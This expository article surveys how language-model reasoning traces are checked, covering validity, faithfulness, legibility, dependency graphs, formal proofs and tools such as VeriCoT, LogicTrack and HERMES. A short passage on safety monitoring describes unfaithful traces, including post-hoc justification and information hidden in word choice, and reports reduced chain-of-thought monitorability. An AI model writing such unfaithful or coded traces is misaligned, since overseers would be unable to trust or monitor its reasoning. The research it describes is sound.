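# Checking the written reasoning of language models, and how much a checker must hold in mind at once

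## What does it mean to check a model's written reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A chatbot writes everything this way, from recipes to proofs.

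Language models answer hard questions better when they write out some working first. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this at length, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the kind of text that led to success more likely. The working can run to thousands of tokens. People disagree about whether it is really reasoning, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks in its title. A more neutral name for the text is a reasoning trace. "Chain of thought" means the same thing.

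*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), divides an exchange with a model into a query, a trace and an answer, and the trace into steps. A step is one unit of the trace that states a new claim or makes a new move. Models do not reliably mark where a step ends, so the checker has to divide the trace. The simplest method is to split it at every sentence or blank line, but layout depends on a model's training text, so a step may be a single multiplication in one model's trace and a whole paragraph in another's. Some researchers have a second model do the splitting instead.

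Each step relies on premises, which can be earlier steps, facts in the question, or background knowledge such as the multiplication table. The person, program or model that checks a trace is its verifier. The verifier's basic job is to determine whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from its premises.

That is only one of the things people mean when they ask whether a model reasoned well. They may want to know whether the answer is right, whether the text reflects what produced the answer (its faithfulness), or whether a given reader could follow and check it (its legibility). A response can easily have one of these properties and lack the others.

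### A right answer from a wrong step

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid because no rule of arithmetic allows striking out a shared digit. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2.

Algebra shows why the pupil's method gave the right answer. The fraction has the form (10a + b)/(10b + c), where b is the shared digit. It equals a/c only when c(9a + b) = 10ab, and the digits 1, 6 and 4 satisfy this because both sides equal 60. The only other fractions of this form below one that satisfy it are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who set only these four problems and checked only the answers would conclude that the pupil could reduce fractions.

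Language models do something similar on real problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. They labelled each solution's final answer as right or wrong and marked the first false step, if there was one. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those, about one in six, contained a false step. Some of the 24 may be harmless slips, because a false step was marked whether or not the answer depended on it. Physicists and a panel of models labelled solutions independently, and on those that both had labelled, they agreed about the final answer 95.6% of the time but about whether there was an error only 79.3% of the time.

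The share can be larger on harder mathematics. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 test set in which 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer to olympiad-level problems contained an invalid step.

Valid inferences can also lead to a wrong answer. A model might miscopy 16/64 as 16/46, then correctly reduce that to 8/23. Lee and Hockenmaier classify the copying error separately, as a lack of groundedness in the question, and use "validity" only for the inference itself.

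### What produced the answer, and who can read it

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the model's answer. For example, 16/64 = 1/4 is well known because striking out the sixes happens to give the right result, so a model might recall 1/4 from training and then write that it divided the top and bottom by 16. Every step of that trace is valid, but the trace is unfaithful because the model didn't get its answer by dividing. If the model instead got 1/4 by striking out the sixes and wrote that down, the trace would be faithful but invalid.

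Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached the answer. No single test is enough, though, because a trace can be unfaithful in different ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three. The model may settle on an answer and justify it afterwards, as in the division by 16. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words reveal nothing about that computation. Or the trace may carry information in a hidden code, such as the choice of particular words. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, hold that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because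 nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers use "faithful" differently, to mean that a text is consistent with the question and the earlier steps. This sense is much closer to validity, and a trace can be faithful in this sense while completely misrepresenting how it was produced.

Legibility depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether someone with the same command of language as the user could follow the trace, and they have a model score it from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The score deliberately ignores correctness, so confused reasoning that pursues wrong approaches can still earn a 4. Even a flawless derivation earns a 0 if it is in Chinese and the user asked in English. A second score, for coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the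 reasoning the user would have needed to reach the same answer.

However, the legibility score measures how well a reader can follow a text, which is easier than checking it. A reader can understand each sentence of a long derivation and still be unable to say whether the ninth step follows from the second and the fifth.

Much of the current interest in these distinctions comes from safety monitoring, in which a second model reads traces for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor needs traces that it can read and that reflect the real computation, which is why Davies and Bearman want developers to report legibility and faithfulness separately. This is pressing because OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

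### Answers that need no trace

A verifier who cares only about the answer can sometimes ignore the trace altogether. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns maps that take in several numbers and return equally many, each computed by a polynomial. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, another polynomial, which measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Near any point where the determinant is not zero, different inputs give different outputs. The conjecture held that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two inputs, however far apart, could share an output.

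On July 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which had come out of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two calculations settle the question. The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can quickly confirm the output for the first input, because x and y are zero and every term except a single z disappears.

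The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Finding the map was harder, because the determinant of a map of this degree could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which had to cancel, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

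So nobody had to read the model's working to know that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. The check does not show why such a map exists. Tao devoted most of his post to explaining that, rebuilding the example from the multiplication of a linear and a quadratic polynomial until it seemed less surprising.

Other answers can be checked on their own in the same way. Anyone can substitute a solution back into its equation, or check a completed sudoku. But the Jacobian conjecture also shows that these cases are special. If it had been true, no list of three inputs could have proved it, because a claim about every polynomial map needs an argument. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote, and if the conjecture is true there, someone will have to prove it and someone else will have to check the proof.

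Most answers are of this second sort, such as a derivation in physics, a diagnosis, or a reading of a contract. An official answer key can also be wrong, since its author had to reason correctly too. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

### How steps depend on one another

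Where the answer does rest on an argument, the verifier has to know which steps rest on which. Suppose a customer buys three notebooks at $4 each and five pens at $3 each, and pays with a $50 note. A model's trace might read:

1. The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars.
2. The pens cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 15 = 27 dollars.
4. The change is 50 − 27 = 23 dollars.

The steps are written in a column, but a step doesn't always depend on the one above it. A dependency graph has a dot for each step and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. Here, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 (the subtotals) to step 3 (the total), and from step 3 to step 4 (the change), so the graph looks like a letter Y. No arrow joins steps 1 and 2 because neither uses the other, so the model could have written them in either order. There is also no arrow from step 1 to step 4, because the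 price of the notebooks affects the change only through the total. A fuller graph would include the facts in the question, with arrows from the prices and quantities to the subtotals and from the banknote to step 4.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) turns models' solutions to mathematics problems into graphs of this kind. It defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The premises of step 3 above are steps 1 and 2.

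The graph helps locate where an error began. If step 2 had read 5 × 3 = 18, the total would have come out as 30 and the change as 20. Both figures are wrong, even though the addition and subtraction are correct. Mukherjee and colleagues call the mistake in step 2 a native error and its consequences in steps 3 and 4 accumulation errors. A verifier that checks only whether each step follows from its premises will flag step 2 alone. The repair belongs there, and step 1 needs no change.

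The arrows are less certain in ordinary prose than in a sum, mainly because writers leave so much background knowledge unsaid, so two careful people can draw different graphs of the same trace. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of researchers marked it as a necessary step in a set of science explanations, and another marked it as unnecessary.

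### Why memory matters

To judge any step, a verifier needs to have its premises in view. In the shopping sum, it can't check step 3 without the two subtotals. Once it has confirmed the total, it no longer needs the subtotals, since step 4 uses only the total and the banknote. In a long trace, a step's premises may be several pages back, among many unrelated statements.

Showing the verifier the whole trace at once does not necessarily help. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports that a language model asked to judge entire chains answered "Correct" for most of them, valid or not. The researchers suspected that irrelevant premises caused this, so they gave the model one step at a time, with only the premises that step required. Their explanation was a conjecture about models far weaker than today's, but Mukherjee and colleagues later built their own method on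 the same principle.

How much a verifier must hold also depends on how the author arranged the argument. If a trace for a hundred-item receipt works out every subtotal before adding any of them, the verifier has to keep a hundred numbers at hand. If the trace keeps a running total instead, the verifier never needs more than three numbers at once: the old total, the next subtotal and the new total. Both traces use the same number of multiplications and additions and reach the same answer, but they differ in the largest number of lines the verifier must keep in memory at once, which is known in mathematical logic as proof space.

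## How does a model's reasoning trace differ from a formal proof?

A program can check a formal proof without understanding it. The proof uses a fixed language, whose grammar determines exactly which strings of symbols are sentences, and a finite list of rules determines which sentences may follow from which. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of such sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. Here is a short one, in which ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then":

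1. ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) (assumption)
2. cat(Fae) (assumption)
3. cat(Fae) → carnivore(Fae) (from 1, putting Fae in place of x)
4. carnivore(Fae) (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)

Modus ponens is the rule that lets you write down Q if you have P and P → Q. To check line 4, a program confirms that line 2 matches the left side of line 3 and that line 4 matches the right side. It only compares strings of symbols, so the proof would still pass if every "cat" became "wumpus". The notes in brackets list each line's premises, so the proof already contains its dependency graph.

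The drawback of a formal proof is its length. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, notes that deriving even a straightforward result about whole numbers from the axioms of set theory can take thousands of inferences, and that one wrong inference invalidates the whole derivation. With proof assistants such as Lean, people write bigger steps and the software fills in the small ones, but the result is still much longer than ordinary mathematics. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, compared two versions of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sums of sets. The published proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar items, while the Lean version has at least 910 separate statements.

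### What a trace contains

A model might write, "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at 10:15." This conclusion depends on an hour having 60 minutes and both stations being in the same time zone. A formal proof would have to state both premises. Mathematicians leave premises out too. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) cites a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, which goes straight from "a² is even" to "a is even". A student who doesn't see why has to prove a small theorem to fill the gap. Hamami considers a gap acceptable if readers share the knowledge needed to fill it and can do so in a reasonable time.

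The steps in a reasoning trace also vary in size. A model may use one line for 7 × 8 = 56 and then write "by symmetry, the other three cases are the same", which covers most of the argument. In a formal proof, each line applies one rule once. A Lean user can write a single command for a long stretch of reasoning, but Lean expands the command before checking it.

Many steps in a trace are not deductions. For example, a model might be asked for the greatest number of regions a circle can be divided into when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge. It might try one to five points, get 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and guess that the number keeps doubling. The guess is wrong, because six points give at most 31 regions. Trying small cases is a sensible way to look for a pattern, but no rule of inference lets the model conclude from five cases that the pattern always holds.

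A model might also rely on an estimate, rejecting 24,960 as the value of 48 × 52 because the answer should be about 50 × 50 = 2,500. To make this a deduction, it would have to replace "about" with a definite bound, such as 48 × 52 < 50 × 60 = 3,000. Models also recall results, sometimes without all their conditions. "A continuous function has a maximum" is true on a closed interval, but 1/x has no maximum between 0 and 1 if the endpoints are excluded. When a formal proof uses a known theorem, the proof checker verifies that every condition holds.

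A reasoning trace can include false starts and retractions, whereas a formal proof has no line that cancels an earlier one. When looking for a positive whole number with x² + x = 12, a model may write, "Try x = 4. That gives 20, too big. Try x = 3. That works." It may also retract something it has already asserted: "Wait, I divided by x − 1, which could be zero." Every step that used the division is then in doubt, and the model may never identify those steps.

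A formal proof can cite an earlier result by line number, but a model tends to restate the result, and the restatement may not match the original. For example, "x is at most 3" can become "x is 3" a page later.

Lastly, a model may make an assumption and then state a conclusion as if it didn't depend on that assumption. Asked whether the square of every whole number is a multiple of 4, it might write, "Suppose n is even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is a multiple of 4. So the answer is yes." This proves only that n² is a multiple of 4 *if* n is even. The square of 3 is 9, which is not a multiple of 4. In a formal proof, everything derived from an assumption depends on it until a rule discharges it, here by making it the "if" part of a conditional statement.

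### The raw trace and the solution written after it

Reasoning models usually write two texts: a long raw trace, and then a tidier solution for the user. A raw trace on whether 221 is prime might go like this:

1. 221 is odd, so 2 doesn't divide it.
2. Its digits add up to 5, so 3 doesn't divide it, and it doesn't end in 0 or 5, so 5 doesn't either.
3. 7 × 31 = 217 and 11 × 20 = 220, so 7 and 11 don't divide it.
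4. So 221 is prime.
5. Wait, 13 × 13 = 169 is less than 221, so I should check 13 as well.
6. 13 × 17 = 221.
7. So 221 is not prime.

The solution might be the single sentence "221 = 13 × 17, so it is not prime." Like a textbook, a solution still has unstated premises and uneven steps, but it omits the false starts and most of the repetition.

However, the model writes the solution separately from the trace. It can leave out a guess that the trace relied on or add an argument that the trace never contained, so a verifier who approves the solution has not checked the trace.

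### When a program could parse the whole trace

Early traces were much tidier, and Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, could turn theirs into formal proofs and check every step by machine. A program generated the questions in their test set, PrOntoQA, from small formal proofs. One question lists facts such as "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", adds that Fae is a cat, and asks whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Eight worked examples came before each question, and the model wrote its own reasoning in the same simple sentences. A parser could therefore translate each sentence into logic, and a program could test whether it followed from earlier ones.

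The program also tested whether a step skipped anything and whether it led toward the goal. From "Fae is a carnivore" and "Carnivores are mammals", a model can validly infer that Fae is a mammal, but this does not help show that Fae is not herbivorous. Saparov and He call such steps misleading.

They tested versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's models of the time, in 48 experiments with 400 questions each. Only the strongest model did better than chance. The longest questions needed five steps and used made-up animals so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real ones. On these questions, 93.2% of its steps were valid under the rules used in the examples, but its accuracy fell to chance when the facts came in the reverse of the order the proof needed. The model was bad at choosing which valid step to make. When a proof failed, the first mistake was most often a valid but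 misleading step, and the further the model went in the wrong direction, the less likely it was to come back.

A wrong turn no longer has to ruin a model's attempt. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained by reinforcement learning go back over earlier conclusions, work on several subproblems and combine the results. Planning has also improved a lot. A human team had been working on a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, and AI tools from the company Math, Inc. completed it in February 2026, as DeDeo and Duede recount.

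The habits that let a model recover from a mistake also make its trace harder to parse. Saparov and He's grammar only had to handle sentences like "Every cat is a carnivore", and their proofs used one rule, modus ponens, at most five times. Modern traces can include sentences like "Wait, I should check 13 as well", which is neither a premise nor a conclusion. Translating these traces into logic takes other methods, which the next section covers.

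### The links in a long trace

Banfi and colleagues represent these longer traces with a richer kind of dependency graph. Their program, CoT2Graph, cuts a trace at words such as "Wait", "So" and "However", and merges pieces shorter than 100 characters with their neighbours. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then looks at every pair of steps and decides how the earlier one contributes to the later one. It chooses one of five kinds of link, or none:

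- inference, where the later step follows directly from the earlier one
- background, where the earlier step supplies a fact or assumption that the later one uses
- observation, where the later step comments on the earlier one
- meta-reflection, where the later step plans or checks the reasoning
- repetition, where both steps express the same thing

Inference links and many background links correspond to the arrows from premises in a formal proof, but the other kinds of link have no real counterpart. For example, line 5 of the trace about 221 is a meta-reflection on line 4, which means it raises doubt about line 4's conclusion without using it as a premise.

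The traces came from three fairly small open models, two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Xiaomi, mostly answering graduate-level science questions from GPQA. For one of the DeepSeek models, 545 traces averaged 62 steps each, or about 1,900 pairs of steps per trace for Llama to label. To check Llama's labels, two people and a Claude model independently labelled 95 links, and their majority label matched Llama's 85.3% of the time. The sample deliberately mixed the kinds of link, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

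About 10.8% of steps belonged to a group of repetitions. CoT2Graph merges each group into a single node, which can create loops in the graph where a model returned to an earlier result. Merging shortened the traces by 6.6% on average. Short traces had almost no repetition, which began to appear at around 35 to 45 steps. In the longest third of traces, merging removed 19.2% of steps. These figures are tentative because the 95 links included only two that the majority called repetitions.

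Another model, GPT-5 Mini, marked steps that added nothing new or had nothing to do with the solution. Removing them cut the traces by a further 49.0% of their original length. Banfi and colleagues attribute this to inefficient reasoning, and interpret the 6.6% as useful checking and exploration. But GPT-5 Mini probably marked too many steps as redundant. For the longest traces of the smaller DeepSeek model, the two cuts add up to 98.9%, leaving about one step in a hundred, which is hardly enough to answer a graduate-level physics question.

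Banfi and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace's final answer was right, using the positions of the steps in the graph and the links between them, but not the text. For the smaller DeepSeek model, the predictions were correct 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for predictions based on the trace's length alone. The gains for the other two models were 7.8 and 3.4 percentage points. The network relied most on early planning steps in traces with correct answers, and more on middle steps that combined many earlier lines of reasoning in traces with wrong answers. A verifier needs the most premises in view to check those middle steps, though the study doesn't establish that they caused the errors.

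A similar network picked out only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had judged wrong, and 7.0% of those it had judged partly wrong. A miscalculation can have the same links as a correct calculation, so someone still has to read the step.

### Does an informal proof stand for a formal one?

Published mathematical proofs also have gaps and uneven steps, but mathematicians trust them anyway. One explanation, which Hamami calls the standard view, is that a rigorous proof is one that a routine translation would turn into a formal proof, where "routine" means mechanical, however tedious.

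Hamami describes how the translation could work. Mathematicians in training turn results they have proved into rules they can apply in one step. A student who has proved that n is even whenever n² is even can then go directly from "a² is even" to "a is even". To formalize a proof, one first fills its gaps with steps that a trained reader would recognise immediately. One then replaces each of those steps with the proof the reader originally learned, repeating this until only basic rules and axioms remain. Finally, one rewrites the expanded proof in a formal system.

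The philosopher Jody Azzouni holds a looser version, in which an ordinary proof indicates that a formal derivation exists but need not be a sketch of it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) write in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that Azzouni uses this to explain why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. The program Carl and Koepke describe in *Interpreting Naproche* gives his view some practical support, since it automatically turns simple proofs in ordinary language into derivations.

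Avigad accepts the standard view but thinks it doesn't explain how a referee who reads a few pages can be confident that a derivation exists. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step of a derivation, the chance of judging all 100 steps correctly is about 37%, and for 400 steps it is below 2%. Derivations are often far longer than that. Avigad argues that informal proofs tolerate small errors. Mathematicians divide them into lemmas they can repair separately, state claims in general terms so that a counterexample is easy to spot, and often know more than one way to reach a result.

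The mathematician Yehuda Rav is the best-known critic of the standard view. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, Rav (1999) imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. He also argued that formalizing a proof separates it from its meaning. When an author writes "it follows that", readers work out why from their understanding of the subject, and Rav held that a formal system cannot capture this. In a later paper, he argued that mathematicians do not proceed by following the axioms and rules of logic, just as planets do not consult the differential equations that describe their motion.

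Avigad replies that appeals to meaning and understanding are too vague to explain what makes a proof correct. He also argues that if rigour had nothing to do with formalization, it would be a mystery why proofs can generally be formalized when people try. Weatherall and Wolfson, who side with the critics, answer this second point by arguing that logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs mathematicians were already writing. In *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, Larvor (2016) adds that if a proof works by showing that a derivation exists, then the derivation's existence is itself a mathematical claim that needs justification.

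Someone who only wants to know whether an argument is valid can set aside much of this disagreement. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that formal proofs are generally available for arguments that mathematicians accept, but they deny that a proof's value comes from the availability of a formal version.

When a formal proof is used to check an informal argument, it matters which formal proof it is. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one to get M, and observes that no number from 2 to N divides M. It then concludes that M is prime, which doesn't follow. If N is 5, for example, M is 121, or 11 × 11. The theorem is easy to prove in Lean, but that proof wouldn't vindicate the faulty argument. DeDeo and Duede therefore require a formal counterpart to represent the theorem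 adequately and to track the steps of the original argument.

### What happens to the abandoned lines

A raw trace with a false start does not meet this standard. In the trace about 221, line 4 falsely concludes that 221 is prime, so no step of a sound formal proof could correspond to that line. Hamami's account also requires every inference in a proof to be valid. The trace fails both standards, even though the model corrected itself and its final argument is good.

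A verifier could delete the abandoned lines and apply the standard view to the rest. That is easy here because lines 6 and 7 are enough, but the verifier has to identify which lines to delete. The word "Wait" is an unreliable guide, since it often introduces a check that confirms what came before. Deleting a whole failed attempt is also unsafe. If the question had asked for the smallest prime factor of 221, the answer would depend on lines 1 to 3, which rule out every prime below 13 but belong to the failed argument that 221 is prime.

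A verifier can keep some false starts by rewriting them as deductions. "Try x = 4. That gives 20, too big" becomes "if x = 4, then x² + x = 20, which is too big, so x is not 4", a valid deduction that discharges its assumption. This works only when the attempt refutes something, so it doesn't work when a model gives up on an integral because the algebra is getting messy.

Avigad's point about tolerance applies only partly to reasoning traces. A trace that reaches the same result in two ways provides some extra support for it. If three independent methods each fail a quarter of the time, all three will fail in only one case in 64. But a model's second attempt is not independent of its first, because the same model writes both, with the first attempt in its context, and can easily repeat a mistake.

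Formalizing the polished solution avoids the problem of abandoned lines of reasoning, but it verifies the solution rather than the trace. That is enough for a user who wants a proof that 221 is not prime, but not for a safety monitor checking whether the reasoning in the trace was sound.

So the standard view can apply to a raw trace only after someone has worked out which lines the model still relies on at the end. The verifier therefore has more to remember than it would with a formal proof, because it must keep track of withdrawn results and anything that depended on them, as well as the results still in use.

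## Can a trace be translated into logic and checked by machine?

Saparov and He relied on a fixed grammar, but newer systems translate with a language model, which can attempt almost any sentence. This automatic translation of ordinary text into a formal language is called autoformalization. A program can then check the formula, but the result applies to the trace only if the formula means the same as the original sentence, a property called translation fidelity.

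### One trace, step by step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that works this way and explain it with a question about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. According to a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. Does Charlie qualify in 2023? A model answers in four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
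2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

VeriCoT has a language model translate the trace into logic one step at a time. Step 2, for example, becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The model has to reuse its existing symbols and may add a new one only when none of them fits. Otherwise it might call the boy "charlie" in step 1 and "child1" in step 4, and the formulas would refer to two different people. If several attempts to translate a step fail, VeriCoT marks it as untranslatable.

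The formula then goes to Z3, a solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. VeriCoT uses it to compare the new formula with everything established so far. There are three possible results:

- The earlier statements cannot be true together with the negation of the new formula. They therefore entail it, and the step is valid.
- The earlier statements cannot be true together with the new formula itself. The step contradicts them.
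- Both combinations are possible, so the earlier statements leave the step open.

Z3 can't settle step 2 at first, because it has Charlie's year of birth but nothing that connects year of birth to age. VeriCoT therefore prompts the language model for a missing premise, which may come from the question, the document or common sense. The model returns the premise that a person's age in any year is at most that year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, step 2 now follows. Step 3 follows once the model has translated the rule in the document, because anyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. Step 4 needs no new premise.

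Some missing premises are so obvious that a human reader would never notice them. Suppose the question had said that Bob was Charlie's father. Z3 also treats "father" and "parent" as unrelated symbols, so VeriCoT would have to add the premise that a father is a parent before it could apply the benefits rule. If the model can't find a premise that makes a step follow, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

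These premises can easily leave something out. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had read "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But the premise above doesn't contradict that step, because an age of 14 satisfies both "at most 15" and "at most 18". The solver could neither prove nor refute the step unless the model also supplied a lower limit, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023, which would refute it.

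### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The questions came from ProofWriter (puzzles built from small artificial sets of rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about tax law). A trace passes if every step follows from the premises VeriCoT has collected. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

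| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Traces that passed when VeriCoT could not add premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Right answers, all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right answers, traces that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers, traces that failed | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Almost no trace passed on its explicit statements alone. On ProofWriter, a pass was a good sign that the answer was right. On the medical and legal questions, traces that failed reached the right answer about as often as traces in general, so a failure was little evidence of a wrong answer. These figures test VeriCoT only indirectly, because they measure whether the answers were right, not whether the steps were.

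The added premises are also a weak point, because any step will follow if the model can add whatever premise it needs, including the step itself. VeriCoT can therefore have a second model judge the premises. This model accepted 84% to 93% of the premises drawn from common sense, depending on the data.

Feng and colleagues also let Claude rewrite its failed traces after seeing what had gone wrong. The share of traces that passed rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points on each. The rewriting mostly produced traces that were easier to justify formally.

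VeriCoT is poorly suited to a raw trace with false starts because it never removes a statement it has accepted. If the model later retracts one, the solver reports a contradiction, even though the retraction may be the best step in the trace.

### Checking during the reasoning

VeriCoT checks a trace only after it is complete, when one error may already have spoiled every step after it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must state the facts a step uses, the background knowledge the step assumes, and its conclusion. LogicTrack then gives the step a score that combines the solver's verdict with a check of the step's premises. If the score is too low, LogicTrack discards the step and the model tries again, with a note on what failed.

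Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini improved the most among the commercial models, from 70.7% correct answers to 78.5% on average. The share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell in most cases. For Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, that share fell from 75.6% to 27.8%.

LogicTrack selects steps with much the same test that later scores them, so the share of unverified steps would tend to fall even if the reasoning were no better. With LogicTrack, Gemini's accuracy on FOLIO dropped slightly, from 79.3% to 77.6%. On LogiQA, another dataset, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. A step can also be correct even if the solver can't verify it. Without LogicTrack, GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter question correctly, yet the solver couldn't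 verify a quarter of its steps.

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets a model use Lean to check each important step of its mathematical reasoning. One model translates the step into Lean. To test the translation, HERMES turns the Lean statement back into English, and a model compares the result with the original. A prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, then looks for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. The reasoning model receives a result of true, false or no verdict. HERMES stores the proved steps and supplies the three most relevant ones as premises when it translates a later step.

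DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 21 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with this help and 15 without it. On MATH-500, an easier set, its score rose from 95.8% to 98.4%. The prover found proofs for 87% of the steps that HERMES translated on MATH-500 and 76% on the AIME. Many of the steps it could neither prove nor refute were in geometry. Lean's library contains over 56,000 definitions and results in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry, so the prover has fewer to use in geometry proofs.

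People compared a sample of the Lean statements with the original steps and judged 86% of them faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on the AIME. The model submitted about ten steps per AIME problem. If each translation had an independent 80% chance of being faithful, all ten would be faithful in about one problem in nine.

### Dividing the work differently

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks a trace without translating all of it into logic. First, a model lists the facts and constraints in the question without seeing the trace, which stops it from omitting a constraint that the trace has broken. A model then rewrites the trace as a kind of program. Software runs the calculations and confirms that each step cites only earlier ones, and a language model judges the remaining deductions one at a time.

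Zhong and colleagues compared VeryTrace with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft and answers them in ordinary language. They used the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model:

- On the AIME, the model solved 25 of 30 problems alone, 26 with Chain-of-Verification and 27 with VeryTrace.
- On planning a robot's route across a grid, it succeeded in 60.3%, 70.0% and 89.3% of cases.
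- On working out how people in a story are related, it scored 36.0%, 70.3% and 70.0%.

Running the calculations helped most on the robot task, where the software could update the robot's position after every move and test it against the obstacles. The family stories contained little to calculate, and VeryTrace did no better there than the check in ordinary language.

Another approach is to train the model to write steps that a machine can check. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Alongside its prose, the model writes an entry for each step, giving the step's identifier, the premises it depends on, the rule it applies and its conclusion as a formula. A step may depend on at most four premises. A prover checks every entry. During training, the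 model earned the full reward of 1 only if its answer was right and every entry passed, and 0.3 if the answer was right but some entry failed.

Chen and colleagues tested a model on ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems that come with formal versions, so the model didn't have to formalize the question. When they rewarded only right answers, the model got 91.3% of the hard problems right, but a larger model judged only 22.0% of the traces to be both right and valid throughout. When they also rewarded the steps, these figures rose to 93.0% and 76.1%.

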